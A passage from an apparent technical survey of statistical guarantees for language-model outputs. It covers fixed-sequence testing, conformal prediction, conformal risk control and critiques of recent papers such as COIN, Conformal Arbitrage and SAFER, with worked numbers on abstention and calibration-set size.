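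The first of two common ways to arrange the tests is the *Bonferroni correction*, which divides δ by the number of settings. With 15 thresholds and δ = 5%, each test gets 0.33%. For a loss averaged over all 1,000 prompts, such as the overall released-failure rate, the Hoeffding margin then grows from 3.9 to 5.3 percentage points. With 200 thresholds it would be only 6.4 points, because the margin depends on the logarithm of the number of settings. For rare failures, the effect is easier to see in the number of examples needed. Certifying a released risk of 1% takes 299 released answers without a failure if there is one threshold, 568 if there are 15, and 826 if there are 200.

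*Fixed-sequence testing* gives every test the full δ, but the evaluator must declare the order in advance and stop at the first threshold that fails. The reasoning is the same as for risk-controlling prediction sets. The method works on a finite list of thresholds even if the risk goes up and down from one threshold to the next.

Suppose the company fixed five thresholds before the test, and its 1,000 prompts gave the results below. The bounds are one-sided Clopper–Pearson bounds. Fixed-sequence testing uses δ = 5% at every step, and Bonferroni uses 1%.

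| Threshold λ | Released | Failures among them | Bound, fixed sequence | Bound, Bonferroni |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 350 | 0 | 0.85% | 1.31% |
| 0.8 | 500 | 1 | 0.95% | 1.32% |
| 0.7 | 650 | 2 | 0.97% | 1.29% |
| 0.6 | 800 | 5 | 1.31% | 1.63% |
| 0 (release all) | 1,000 | 20 | 2.9% | 3.3% |

Fixed-sequence testing lets the company certify λ = 0.7 and answer 65% of prompts, while Bonferroni doesn't let it certify any threshold. Splitting the data would also have failed. If the company had used 300 prompts to choose λ = 0.7, it would have released about 455 answers to the other 700, and a single failure among those answers would have given a bound of 1.04%, just above the target.

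The 35% abstention rate is far above the 1.0% floor, mostly because of the score. If the score had ranked all the failures at the bottom, the company could have certified 1% while withholding only 16 answers, so the statistics account for little of the difference.

When fixed-sequence testing is applied to a language model, a single failure among the most confident answers can prevent certification. If one of the 350 most confident answers had failed, the first bound would have been 1.35%, and the search would have ended with no certificate, even if every later threshold would have passed. A first threshold that released fewer than 299 answers could not have passed even with no failures. It is sensible to start at a threshold that should release comfortably more than 299 answers, and the company has to choose it without looking at the losses.

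### Kotte's 716 configurations

Kotte applied fixed-sequence testing to six open-weight models and eight datasets. The tasks were extracting names, answering questions, multiple-choice classification, and filling in fields in JSON (a structured text format). The method gives a high-probability guarantee, and the proof is explicitly a Learn then Test argument, although Kotte calls the method "conformal risk control".

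Each of the 716 configurations combines a model, a dataset, a confidence score and a target of 5%, 10%, 15% or 20%. With δ = 10%, Hoeffding's bound certified 51 configurations, empirical Bernstein 72, and a betting test 80. The betting test accumulates evidence, example by example, against the hypothesis that the risk exceeds α. Bernstein certified every configuration that Hoeffding did, and the betting test certified every configuration that Bernstein did.

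The totals hide a sharp divide between tasks:

| Task | Configurations | Hoeffding | Empirical Bernstein | Betting test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JSON fields | 88 | 47 | 65 | 72 |
| All other tasks | 628 | 4 | 7 | 8 |

The JSON task is the document-extraction task from the previous section. Its average loss of 0.033 is below every target except in a few model-specific cases, and its variance is tiny, so a better bound raises the certified share from 53% to 82%. On the other tasks, the average loss ranged from 0.33 to 0.80, and the best method certified about 1%. A tighter bound only shrinks the margin added to the observed risk, so it doesn't help when the released risk is above the target.

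More calibration data would not have helped much. When Kotte raised the calibration share from 10% to 40% of each dataset, the betting test's certification rate over all tasks rose from 4.2% to 10.5%. Raising the share to 70% added only 1.4 percentage points.

Kotte attributes the failures on hard tasks to the abstention floor. This seems to me only part of the explanation, since an average floor of 40% for name extraction at α = 10%, taken literally, leaves room to certify the other 60% of outputs. The weak scores described above account for much of the rest, and the design of the search probably accounts for some. His scan starts at the strictest threshold that releases at least 20 calibration examples and stops at the first failed test. But 20 examples are too few to pass any of his three tests, even if none of the examples fails. The table gives the smallest failure-free released set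 that each test can certify at δ = 10%, with Clopper–Pearson for comparison.

| Test | α = 5% | α = 10% | α = 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hoeffding (Kotte's version) | 600 | 150 | 38 |
| Empirical Bernstein | 141 | 71 | 36 |
| Betting test | 95 | 49 | 26 |
| Clopper–Pearson | 45 | 22 | 11 |

A scan could therefore pass its first step only if many outputs shared the highest scores, so that the first threshold released far more than 20 of them. Where scores were spread out, the scan stopped before it reached thresholds with enough data. The 51, 72 and 80 certificates are valid, but these counts underestimate how many configurations one could certify with a better starting point.

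In the main run, no certified configuration exceeded its target on the test data. Across five random splits of the data, the betting test made 409 certifications, and one of the certified configurations exceeded its target. That is far below the permitted 10%, although the splits reuse the same examples and so are not independent trials.

### Looser targets reverse the order of the bounds

The hard tasks begin to pass at target failure rates of 30% and 40%. At 40%, the best bound certifies 28% of the combinations of model, dataset and score for name extraction, 13% for question answering and 19% for classification. Kotte suggests that a 40% target could still be useful for triage, where the alternative is no guarantee.

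At these targets, Hoeffding outperforms empirical Bernstein. Of 179 combinations at α = 30%, Hoeffding certifies 42, the betting test 41 and Bernstein 35. In one question-answering case, the threshold released 222 examples with an observed risk of 21.6%. Hoeffding's bound was 29.8%, just under the 30% target, and Bernstein's was 31.6%. Bernstein loses its advantage because the variance of a pass/fail loss grows as the failure rate approaches one half. Kotte derives the target above which Hoeffding can outperform Bernstein. For δ = 10%, it is at least 16.9%, and with 600 released examples it is 23%.

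An evaluator can avoid choosing between the two by using the Hoeffding–Bentkus test or, for pass/fail losses, the simpler Clopper–Pearson. Hoeffding–Bentkus is the standard test in Learn then Test. It combines the Chernoff form with a bound based on the binomial distribution, and it can never do worse than Hoeffding. When Kotte tried it, it certified 94 of the 716 configurations, including all those that the other three tests certified. He left it out of his main results because it comes closer to the permitted error probability. Over five splits, 6 of its 479 certifications (1.3%) exceeded the target on test data. The permitted rate is 10%, so there seems to be little reason to prefer the looser bounds.

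### COIN

In *COIN* (AAAI 2026), Wang, Duan and colleagues use Clopper–Pearson to calibrate the threshold for question answering. Their system generates one answer per question and releases it if an uncertainty score is low enough. They set δ = 5% and used half of each dataset for calibration.

With Qwen2.5-14B on the multiple-choice dataset CommonsenseQA, COIN released 85% of the acceptable answers at a target failure rate of 15%. An earlier method, conformal alignment, released 49%. At a target of 19%, COIN released everything. The failure rate on test questions then levelled off at 16.5%, which must be the model's error rate when it answers every question. The abstention floor for the 15% target is therefore only 1.7%, so this was a mild test of selective answering. With less calibration data, COIN became more conservative and stayed below the target. On the open-ended dataset TriviaQA,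 its test failure rate at a 15% target was 12.6% with half the data used for calibration and 10.2% with a tenth.

With another model and a target of 25%, the Hoeffding version of COIN scored 0.92 on the share of acceptable answers released, while the Clopper–Pearson version scored 0.79. Yet for pass/fail losses Clopper–Pearson is never looser than Hoeffding, so on the same data it must release at least as many answers. It scored lower because Wang and colleagues count the share as zero in any trial where the failure rate on the test questions exceeds the target. Clopper–Pearson keeps the failure rate closer to the target, so noise in the test sample pushes it above the target more often, and the scoring favors Hoeffding for being more cautious than necessary.

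COIN's formal rule for choosing a threshold requires every stricter threshold to pass as well, which is fixed-sequence testing. Taken literally, this rule can never certify anything at a useful target, because the strictest thresholds release very few answers, and even five answers without a failure give a bound of 45%. The paper also describes the rule more simply, as taking the loosest threshold whose bound is at most α. This avoids the problem but drops the stopping rule, so any of several unsafe thresholds could pass by chance. COIN defends this by noting that the risk nearly always rises as the threshold loosens, but that does not restore the guarantee. Anyone using COIN for a certificate should fix a starting threshold in advance and stop at the first failure.

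### Certifying prompts when there is no score

Some systems produce no score to threshold. Jawad and colleagues study guardrails in which a general-purpose model reads each user request and answers only "block" or "allow". Token probabilities are unavailable for many hosted models, so the developer can adjust little except the instructions. The risk is the share of attacks the guardrail misses, and the aim is to allow as many harmless requests as possible while keeping that risk below α.

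Learn then Test suits this problem because it doesn't require the settings to have a natural order. The earlier method Prompt Risk Control (2024) used it to choose from a fixed list of prompts. Jawad and colleagues' first procedure generates a pool of prompts from training data, then tests each one on separate attacks with Clopper–Pearson and a Bonferroni correction. Among the prompts that pass, it picks the one that allows the largest number of harmless requests.

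Certifying a missed-attack rate of at most 5% at δ = 5% takes 59 attacks without a miss for one prompt and 117 for a pool of 20, so trying 20 prompts only about doubles the number of attacks needed. The guarantee about usefulness is much weaker. With 20 prompts, 1,000 harmless requests and a further 5% error probability, the chosen prompt's pass rate is guaranteed only to be within 11.6 percentage points of the best certified prompt's.

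Testing a fixed pool fails if no prompt in it passes, so the second procedure rewrites prompts in response to earlier test results. This would normally invalidate the test, because the prompts would depend on the data used to certify them. To prevent this, the search gets information about the certification attacks only through a filter. The filter first computes a bound from the training data. If the certification data confirm the bound, the filter reports only that they do. Otherwise it releases a rounded figure. Each check gets a smaller share of δ than the one before, and the search ends when the allowance runs out. Jawad and colleagues ran experiments on four datasets, covering attacks such as hidden instructions and attempts to extract confidential information. They report that the selected prompts stayed within their targets on held-out tests. The adaptive search was most useful when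 the fixed pool had produced no good certified prompt.

### Thresholds in a chain of models

A *cascade* sends each query to a cheap model first and passes it to a more expensive one if the first model's confidence is too low. Each model has its own threshold, and *Compositional Conformal Risk Control for Multi-Stage LLM Cascades* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) divides the permitted risk among these thresholds.

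The division works because each query stops at no more than one stage. The stages' contributions to the overall released-failure rate therefore add up exactly, whereas their error rates among accepted answers do not. Sun and colleagues choose the thresholds on one part of the data and check each stage's contribution on another. If any stage fails its check, they switch to a fallback policy.

In a three-model cascade with a total budget of 45%, all stages passed on three benchmarks. The rate of accepted errors was 1.3 to 2.0 points lower than with a single check on the whole cascade at the same budget. On one benchmark, the cost of running the models was also 30% lower.

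A budget of 45% is very loose, and the guarantee is only marginal. It also leaves out some errors that users see, because when every stage rejects a query, the cascade still returns its most confident answer, which counts as zero loss even if it is wrong. A buyer should ask for a bound on the error rate of all delivered answers.

### When the average hides the worst outputs

The thresholds so far control an average loss. Suppose one assistant gives every answer a toxicity of 0.02, while another gives 2% of its answers a toxicity of 1 and the rest 0. Both have a risk of 0.02, but most people would rather deploy the first. The *conditional value at risk* (CVaR) averages only the worst outputs. Over the worst 5%, it is 0.02 for the first assistant and 0.4 for the second.

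In *Conformal Tail Risk Control for Large Language Model Alignment*, Chen, Shen and colleagues (2025) calibrate a threshold λ for this kind of risk. For each prompt, they sample several responses and keep those with an automatic toxicity score below λ. People rate the responses in the calibration set, and the loss for a prompt is the worst human rating among the responses kept. Raising λ can only add responses, so the loss never falls as λ rises, and the stepwise search of Bates and colleagues applies. The method remains valid even if the automatic score disagrees with the human raters, but the system will then decline more prompts.

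Chen and colleagues bound the tail average with a normal approximation, and their theorem guarantees the target only in the limit of a large calibration set, although they promise finite-sample guarantees in their introduction. The theorem also assumes a continuous distribution of losses, but declined prompts all have a loss of exactly 0.

The Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality gives a bound that holds at finite sample sizes, by limiting how far the whole observed distribution can stray from the true one. The bound is very loose for extreme tails. With 1,000 prompts and δ = 5%, the two distributions can differ by up to 4.3 percentage points. When averaging over the worst 5% of outputs, the bound therefore sets 86% of that tail to the maximum loss, which makes it nearly vacuous. When averaging over the worst half, it sets only 8.6% of those outputs to the maximum.

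## Covering the next case with conformal prediction and conformal risk control

Conformal methods give a marginal guarantee, which has no δ, unlike the high-probability certificates in the last two sections. The marginal guarantee is weaker but needs fewer examples, and its safety margin shrinks like 1/n instead of 1/√n.

### Split conformal prediction step by step

The most widely used version is *split conformal prediction*, which calibrates on examples kept apart from the model's training data. Suppose the company's assistant answers multiple-choice questions and gives each of four options a confidence, with the four adding up to 1. The company wants to return a set of options that contains the right one at least 95% of the time. Angelopoulos and Bates (2021), in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*, give the procedure:

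1. Choose a score s(x, y) that is higher when answer y fits question x less well. Here it is 1 minus the assistant's confidence in y, so it runs in the opposite direction to a confidence score.
2. Compute the score of the correct answer for each of the n calibration questions.
3. Sort these scores and take the k-th smallest, where k = ⌈(n+1)(1−α)⌉ and ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up. Call it q̂.
4. For a new question, return every option whose score is at most q̂.

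With n = 1,000 and α = 5%, k is 951. If the 951st smallest score is 0.8, the set contains every option with a confidence of at least 0.2. A question with confidences of 0.90, 0.06, 0.03 and 0.01 gets a set of one option, and a question with 0.45, 0.30, 0.15 and 0.10 gets a set of two.

The proof needs only exchangeability. Take the n calibration scores together with the score of the correct answer to the next question, and assume that no two are equal. Because reordering the n+1 scores does not change their joint distribution, the next score is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to n+1. The set contains the correct answer exactly when the next score is at most q̂, which happens exactly when its rank is k or lower. Therefore

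P(the set contains the correct answer) = k/(n+1) ≥ 1 − α

Rounding up adds less than 1 to (n+1)(1−α), so the coverage is also below 1 − α + 1/(n+1). *Universal distribution of the empirical coverage in split conformal prediction* (Marques F., 2023) gives the exact value, k/(n+1), which is 951/1,001 or 95.005% in the example. Conformal prediction is tight in the sense that the average coverage exceeds the target by less than 0.1 percentage points, whereas Hoeffding's margin for the same 1,000 examples was 3.9 points.

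The upper limit on coverage can fail when scores are tied. Ties are common with language models, because a score such as the share of ten sampled outputs that agree can take only a few values. With ties, coverage is still at least 1−α but may be much higher, and the sets are larger than they need to be. Adding tiny random noise to every score breaks the ties and restores the limit.

Prediction sets can be large even when coverage is tight. If the scores were pure noise, each option would have about a 95% chance of entering the set, and the set would contain about 3.8 of the four options on average.

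### A quantile of pass/fail losses is always 0 or 1

Zhang and Kang's bound on the next loss, described in the first section, is the k-th smallest calibration loss. If each loss is 0 for a pass and 1 for a failure, the bound must also be 0 or 1. For n = 1,000 and α = 5%, the bound is the 951st smallest loss, which is 0 if the assistant failed at most 49 times in the test and 1 if it failed 50 or more times. An assistant that never failed therefore gets the same bound as one that failed 49 times, so the bound does not measure the risk R.

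The company must fix α in advance, so the guarantee doesn't cover using the test results to pick the smallest α at which the bound is 0. With 20 failures, that α would be 21/1,001, or 2.1%, which is just the observed failure rate with one failure added. For an assistant with a true failure rate of 2%, an α chosen this way would be below the true rate in about 47% of tests.

### Conformal risk control

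The problem goes away if the method averages the losses instead of taking a quantile. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, consider a setting λ, such as a release threshold, and write Lᵢ(λ) for the loss on example i at that setting. They require that

- the loss never rises as λ grows,
- it never exceeds a known maximum B, and
- at the strictest setting it is always at most α.

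There is also a technical condition on how the loss may jump, which holds automatically for a finite list of settings. The method then picks the smallest λ for which

(n · R̂(λ) + B) / (n + 1) ≤ α

where R̂(λ) is the average loss on the calibration set. If no setting passes, it picks the strictest one. The guarantee is that the expected loss on the next case is at most α.

To use this for the overall released-failure rate, the company counts a loss of 1 when it releases a failure and 0 otherwise. Its strictest setting releases nothing and so has a loss of 0. In the previous section's test, the company released 5 failures with a threshold of 0.6 and 20 with a threshold of 0. For α = 1%, the rule gives 6/1,001 = 0.6% at λ = 0.6 and 21/1,001 = 2.1% at λ = 0, so the company can use λ = 0.6 and answer 80% of prompts. Fixed-sequence testing allowed it to answer only 65%, but gave a stronger guarantee,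 which applied to the released risk and held with 95% probability.

The proof compares λ̂, the setting the rule picks, with λ′, the smallest λ at which the average of all n+1 losses is at most α. Finding λ′ would require knowing the next loss. Because that loss is at most B, any setting that passes the rule also meets the condition for λ′, so λ̂ is at least as large as λ′. Losses never rise with λ, so the next loss at λ̂ is no larger than at λ′. The setting λ′ depends on the n+1 examples but not on their order. By exchangeability, the next case is equally likely to be any of them, so its expected loss at λ′ is their average, which is at most α.

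If the loss records whether a prediction set misses the correct answer, the rule picks the same q̂ as split conformal prediction. The expected loss is also at least α − 2B/(n+1) when the losses are i.i.d. and non-negative and the probability that the loss jumps at any fixed setting is zero. The 2 cannot be improved in general, but for prediction sets it can be replaced by 1. The company's list of five thresholds doesn't meet the condition on jumps, which is why its expected loss at λ = 0.6 is probably nearer 0.5% than 1%.

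Angelopoulos and colleagues tested the method on marking tumours in medical images, with the share of tumour pixels missed as the loss. They used 1,000 calibration images and a target of α = 10%, and repeated the experiment over 1,000 random splits of the data. The loss averaged 9.87% with a standard deviation of 1.1 percentage points, so it was often above 10% on individual splits.

### The smallest useful calibration set

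If α is below 1/(n+1), then k is n+1, but there are only n calibration scores, so the procedure sets q̂ to infinity and every set contains every possible answer. Conformal risk control has the same limit for B = 1, because the rule requires 1/(n+1) ≤ α even if no calibration example failed. Both methods therefore need n to be at least 1/α − 1. The table compares this with the number of failure-free examples that a Clopper–Pearson bound needs.

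| Target α | Conformal methods | Clopper–Pearson, δ = 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 19 | 59 |
| 1% | 99 | 299 |
| 0.1% | 999 | 2,995 |
| 0.01% | 9,999 | 29,956 |

The conformal numbers are about a third as large, but they give the company a weaker guarantee. If n+1 exchangeable results include exactly one failure, that failure is equally likely to be at any position. The probability that all n calibration examples pass and the next case fails is therefore at most 1/(n+1). This bound applies to both events together, not to the probability that the next case fails once the calibration examples have passed.

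Suppose a company has 19 calibration examples and a target failure rate of 5%, and it can release either everything or nothing. The rule lets it release everything only if none of the 19 examples failed. An assistant that fails 10% of the time passes this test with a probability of 13.5%, and the company then releases it at twice the target rate. The guarantee still holds because the company releases nothing in the other 86.5% of tests, where the loss is zero, so the average loss is 1.35%. But a buyer sees only systems that passed, and the guarantee doesn't limit the average failure rate among those.

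### What "marginal" hides

A company calibrates once and then uses the same threshold for thousands of cases, so an unlucky calibration set affects all of them. Vladimir Vovk, one of the inventors of conformal prediction, worked out how much the coverage varies from one calibration set to another. As Angelopoulos and Bates present the result, with i.i.d. data and no ties the realised coverage follows a Beta distribution:

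coverage ~ Beta(n + 1 − l, l), where l = ⌊(n+1)α⌋ and ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down

The realised coverage has this distribution because it is the k-th smallest of n uniform random numbers between 0 and 1. These numbers are the calibration scores, each replaced by the share of the population with a lower score.

For n = 500 and α = 10%, the distribution is Beta(451, 50), with a mean of 90.02% and a standard deviation of 1.3 points. Under this distribution, 48% of calibration sets lead to a miss rate above the 10% target, which is the figure cited from Hultberg and colleagues in the first section. For 5% of sets, the miss rate is above about 12.3%.

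As n grows, the 48% chance of a miss rate above 10% approaches 50%, but the excess shrinks. With 10,000 examples, one calibration set in twenty would have a miss rate above about 10.5%. Angelopoulos and Bates consider 1,000 examples enough for most purposes, since at α = 10% the coverage then usually lies between 88% and 92%. That may be acceptable for a product feature, but a contract limiting the miss rate to 10% would be breached about half the time. With 500 examples, taking the 462nd smallest score instead of the 451st would cut the chance of exceeding 10% to below 5%, which turns the marginal guarantee into a high-probability one.

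The spread also matters to an auditor who retests a conformal system. If the company calibrated on 500 examples and the auditor checks 500 fresh ones, the observed miss rate has a standard deviation of 1.9 points around 10%. A rate of 12% would therefore be no evidence that the company had made a mistake.

The guarantee averages over questions as well as calibration sets, so a system with 90% coverage may miss on every question about a topic that makes up a tenth of the questions.

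### Why the released risk does not fit the rule

As the previous section explained, a stricter threshold can raise the released risk, although it can never raise the overall released-failure rate. Angelopoulos (2026), in *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses*, rewrites the released risk as an average loss, which shows exactly where the rule breaks down. The loss on one output is

- 1 if the system releases it and it fails,
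- 0 if the system releases it and it is acceptable, and
- α if the system withholds it.

The expected value of this loss is at most α exactly when the released risk is at most α. Raising the threshold past a failure's confidence score lowers the loss from 1 to α, but raising it past an acceptable output's score increases the loss from 0 to α. The proof above doesn't apply because it requires losses that never increase as the threshold rises.

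Without that condition, the expected loss can come arbitrarily close to the maximum B, whatever the target. Aldirawi, Li and Guo (2026), in *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses*, analyse a counterexample in which every setting except the strictest has the same true risk p, above α, and the losses at different settings are independent. The rule picks the first setting that passes the calibration check, so with enough settings it will pick one that passes by luck. Suppose p = 20%, α = 10% and there are n = 100 calibration examples. A single setting passes by luck only 0.23% of the time, but with 1,000 settings the expected loss is 18%. With n = 1,000, a lucky pass is very unlikely even across 1,000 settings.

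Angelopoulos and colleagues suggest repairing this by replacing the loss at each setting with the highest loss at that setting or any stricter one. This new loss never rises with λ, so the guarantee holds again. For the released risk, however, the repaired method releases nothing. Every output has a loss of α once the threshold is strict enough to withhold it, so its repaired loss is at least α at every setting. The average is therefore also at least α, and adding B/(n+1) always puts it above the target.

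Two papers from 2026 take different routes around the problem. Aldirawi and colleagues keep the original rule and bound how far the expected loss can exceed the target. For i.i.d. data, m settings and a maximum loss of 1, the excess is at most

√( ln(2m) / (2n) ) + 1 / (2√( 2n ln(2m) ))

With 100 settings, this is 5.6 percentage points for 1,000 examples and 1.8 points for 10,000. They also prove that the rule can exceed its target by an amount of order √(log m / n), so a better proof could not remove the excess, although a different rule might reduce it. An evaluator can subtract the excess from the target in advance and run the rule at the lower level. For the company's five thresholds and 1,000 prompts, the excess is 4.1 points, which is more than its 1% target. The company would need about 17,000 prompts just to bring the excess below 1 point.

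The corrected version is also harder to apply to the released risk, because it assumes that the strictest setting has an expected loss below the *lowered* target, and releasing nothing has a loss of exactly α. The evaluator would have to know beforehand of a threshold whose expected loss is below the lowered target, and finding such a threshold is much of the purpose of calibration.

Angelopoulos instead asks how much the chosen threshold depends on any single example. His correction β measures how much the average loss rises when each example is judged at a threshold computed without it. If the threshold hardly moves, β is small, and running the method at α − β keeps the expected loss below α. For losses that never rise, the original rule has β = 0. For the released risk he proves

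β ≤ 2 · max(α, 1−α) · E[K] / (n+1)

where K is the largest number of places in the confidence ranking that the threshold moves when one example is removed. With n = 1,000 and α = 10%, β is guaranteed to be below 1 percentage point if K averages less than about 5.6. K tends to be small if the confidence score ranks outputs well. It can be large if the failure rate stays close to α over a long stretch of the ranking, which is more likely with the weak scores that language models often provide.

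Angelopoulos tried this on an image classifier with 1,000 calibration images and a target accuracy of 90% among released predictions. He estimated β at 0.006. Accuracy was just below 90% without the correction and slightly above 90% with it. Learn then Test with δ = 10% was much more conservative, as expected from a high-probability method.

This result is promising but cannot yet support a certificate. Angelopoulos estimated β by resampling the calibration data, and he notes that nobody has proved this estimate reliable. His corollary for selective prediction also seems to leave out a factor. It adds β directly to the released risk, but β applies to the combined loss and must first be divided by the share of outputs released. If the system releases half its outputs, a β of 0.6 points allows an excess of 1.2 points. A company that needs a finite-sample guarantee about released answers is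 better off with Learn then Test.

### Conformal Arbitrage

Engineers can often avoid the problem by designing the system so that its loss never rises with λ. *Conformal Arbitrage* (Overman and Bayati, 2025) does this for a pair of models. The *primary* model is cheap or especially helpful, and the *guardian*, which can also be a person, is more accurate or more cautious.

The primary model scores every available answer, and the system keeps those that score within λ of the best. If only one answer remains, the system returns it. Otherwise, the guardian model chooses among the remaining answers. The loss is the guardian's highest score among all the answers minus its highest score among those kept. Raising λ can only add answers, so it never increases the loss, and conformal risk control can therefore be used to choose λ. The method needs scores from the models but no access to their internals.

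The main experiment used a version of TruthfulQA with 684 four-option questions that invite common misconceptions. The primary model was GPT-4.1 nano and the guardian was the larger GPT-4.1. Overman and Bayati counted a loss of 1 when the guardian would have answered correctly but the primary model had eliminated the right option. The target α therefore limits how much accuracy the system can lose, on average, compared with always asking the guardian. They calibrated on 400 questions, tested on the other 284, and averaged over 30 random splits.

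| Target α | Accuracy | Loss of accuracy (points) | Cost per 1,000 questions | Sent to guardian | Gain over random routing (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guardian only | 83.3% | 0 | $0.62 | 100% | – |
| 5% | 80.6% | 2.7 | $0.52 | 79% | +1.6 |
| 10% | 76.6% | 6.7 | $0.41 | 62% | +3.1 |
| 15% | 71.4% | 11.9 | $0.30 | 45% | +2.9 |
| 20% | 67.2% | 16.1 | $0.23 | 34% | +1.9 |
| 25% | 62.1% | 21.2 | $0.19 | 28% | −1.1 |
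| Primary only | 55.9% | 27.4 | $0.03 | 0% | – |

The average drop in accuracy stayed below the target α in every row, partly because the system correctly answers some questions that the guardian alone would have got wrong, and the loss function does not count these gains.

The last column compares the system with a router that picks a model at random and costs the same on average. The gains are modest, and at α = 25% random routing was better. The gains seem to come from the primary model's scores, which show where it is likely to be wrong. Calibration only determines how many questions go to the guardian, though Overman and Bayati conclude that statistical calibration is essential for efficiency. Letting the guardian choose from all four options, instead of only those the primary model had kept, raised accuracy at α = 25% from 62.1% to 68.7% and cost about 10% more.

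A stronger primary model helped more. With GPT-4.1 mini, which scored 77.4% on its own, the system matched the guardian's accuracy at α = 2.5% for 61% of the cost. On MMLU, a broad set of exam questions, the system beat random routing by at most 1.8 points and did slightly worse at the loosest and tightest targets.

A second experiment tested the trade-off between helpfulness and safety on 3,552 prompts from the PKU-SafeRLHF dataset for which people had judged the more helpful of two replies to be less safe. GPT-4.1 rated helpfulness, and the guardian was a rule that picked the reply with the lower severity of harm, which people had labelled on a scale from 0 to 3. Without the guardian, the chosen reply was on average 0.68 severity points worse than the safer one. With the guardian and a target of 0.30, the average was 0.25, and the share of prompts on which the system chose the more helpful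 reply fell from 52% to 33%. A guardian that uses human labels is a best case, since a deployed system would have to estimate severity itself.

The printed calibration rule sets B = 1, although the difference in severity can be as large as 3. With 500 calibration examples, correcting B to 3 would add only 0.004 to the left side of the rule, so the results would hardly change. With 50 examples it would add 0.04, a large part of the 0.10 target.

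*Conformal Arbitrage* claims in its abstract that the long-run frequency of undesirable events will not exceed the user's quota. Conformal risk control doesn't guarantee this for a system calibrated once. That system's long-run frequency is the risk at the threshold chosen from its one calibration set, and only the average of this risk over many calibration sets is guaranteed to be within the quota. In the safety experiment at a target of 0.60, the severity loss averaged 0.571 with a standard deviation of 0.070 across the 30 splits, so it probably exceeded the target on some of them. In its proof that the router is close to optimal, the paper also treats a limit on the average risk as if it held for every calibration set.

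In both experiments, the system chose from a short list of answers. Overman and Bayati note that free text would need a loss designed for it.

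## Applying conformal guarantees to generated text

The multiple-choice assistant in the previous section scored four options and returned those that passed a threshold. An assistant that writes its own answers has no such list. With a vocabulary of 100,000 text fragments, it has 10¹⁸⁰ possible 36-fragment answers. Noorani, Kiyani and colleagues add in *Conformal Prediction Beyond the Seen* that even a well-defined set of such answers would be useless if nobody could list or describe it.

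Free text also has more than one right answer, such as "Paris" and "The capital is Paris", so it makes more sense to require a set to contain at least one acceptable answer than one particular string. A grader then has to decide which answers are acceptable. In *Conformal Language Modeling*, Quach, Fisch and colleagues (2023) used a different grader for each of their three tasks. They accepted a generated chest X-ray report only if an automatic labeller assigned it the same 14 labels as a radiologist's report. For news summaries they required enough word overlap with a human summary, and for trivia questions an exact match. The guarantee fails if the grader is too lenient, but they show that it still holds if the grader is too strict, because every answer a strict grader accepts is acceptable.

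### Sets of sampled answers

Quach and colleagues' system builds a set by sampling answers one at a time. It discards an answer if it is too similar to one already in the set or if the model assigns it too low a probability. After each addition, the system computes a confidence score for the whole set, and it stops when this score is high enough or it has taken 20 samples. The system has three thresholds to calibrate.

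The evaluator calibrates them with Learn then Test, counting a loss of 1 for each prompt whose set contains no acceptable answer. The evaluator uses part of the calibration data to find and order promising combinations, then applies fixed-sequence testing to them on the remaining data. Among the combinations that pass, the evaluator picks one that gives small sets and wastes few samples.

The method guarantees that, with probability at least 1−δ over the calibration set, the set of answers for a new prompt contains at least one acceptable answer with probability at least 1−α. This is a high-probability guarantee, despite the word "conformal" in the paper's title. It does not identify which answer is acceptable, so a radiologist who receives five draft reports still has to work out which one, if any, to trust.

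In 100 trials with δ = 5%, the average miss rate never exceeded the target on any of the three tasks. On the trivia questions from TriviaQA, the best confidence scores produced sets less than half as large as those from taking a fixed number of samples, averaged over a range of targets.

If every sample were acceptable with probability 50%, independently of the others, five samples would include an acceptable answer 97% of the time. At 10% per sample, it would take 29 samples to reach 95%, which is more than the system's limit of 20. But real prompts vary in difficulty. A model with an average accuracy of 50% might always answer half of the prompts correctly and always fail on the other half, in which case extra samples would not help.

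### When the model never samples an acceptable answer

For some share m of prompts, none of the permitted samples is acceptable. A set made only of sampled answers misses on these prompts, whatever thresholds the evaluator chooses. If m exceeds α, the evaluator can refuse to issue a certificate, widen some sets to include every possible answer, or accept a miss rate above α. Quach and colleagues' method returns no valid setting in this case.

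*SAFER* (Wang, Fan and Wang, 2025) makes the refusal an explicit step. The method first looks for the smallest number of samples per question at which a Clopper–Pearson bound on the miss rate is at most α. Adding samples cannot raise the miss rate, so the search needs no correction. If even the largest permitted number fails, the method declares the target infeasible. Unlike the abstention in earlier sections, which applies to individual answers, this refusal abandons the target for all questions. With 1,000 calibration questions, α = 5% and δ = 5%, the check passes only if at most 38 questions lack an acceptable answer.

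An earlier method, TRON, assumed that every question would eventually yield an acceptable answer. In a test on TriviaQA, its miss rate was above 6%, against a target of 3%.

SAFER then removes answers the model assigned a low probability. It applies conformal risk control to the calibration questions that have an acceptable answer among their samples, with a separate target β for the chance of removing all the acceptable answers. The permitted miss rate for the final set is α + β − αβ.

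Wang and colleagues tested five open-weight models on 2,000 questions each from TriviaQA and CoQA, a dataset of questions about a supplied passage. They used half of each dataset for calibration and accepted answers that were similar enough to the reference.

| Dataset | α | β | Permitted miss rate | Average miss rate, range over five models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 5% | 5% | 9.75% | 7.7–8.9% |
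| TriviaQA | 5% | 10% | 14.5% | 12.5–13.8% |
| CoQA | 25% | 5% | 28.75% | 23.5–27.6% |
| CoQA | 25% | 10% | 32.5% | 27.4–31.5% |

For one model on TriviaQA, filtering with β = 10% reduced the average set from 7.9 answers to 5.5. At α = 5%, this raises the permitted miss rate from 5% to 14.5%, which seems a large increase for removing two or three answers. The grader also affects which targets are feasible. On CoQA, weaker models could meet stricter targets when the grader measured word overlap, because the passage supplied the exact wording of the reference answer.

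The paper states that the combined bound holds with probability at least 1−δ, but its proof doesn't establish this. The sampling step has a high-probability guarantee, but the filtering step has only a marginal one. The proof also treats the number of samples as fixed, even though the evaluator chose it using the same calibration questions. For the model with an average miss rate of 8.9%, the reported variation was ±1.3 percentage points, so some splits probably exceeded 9.75%, although noise in the test sample would account for part of the variation. An evaluator who needs a certificate can instead treat each pair of sample number and filter threshold as one setting, count how often its final sets miss, and apply Learn then Test, as Quach and colleagues do.

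### Adding "everything else" to the set

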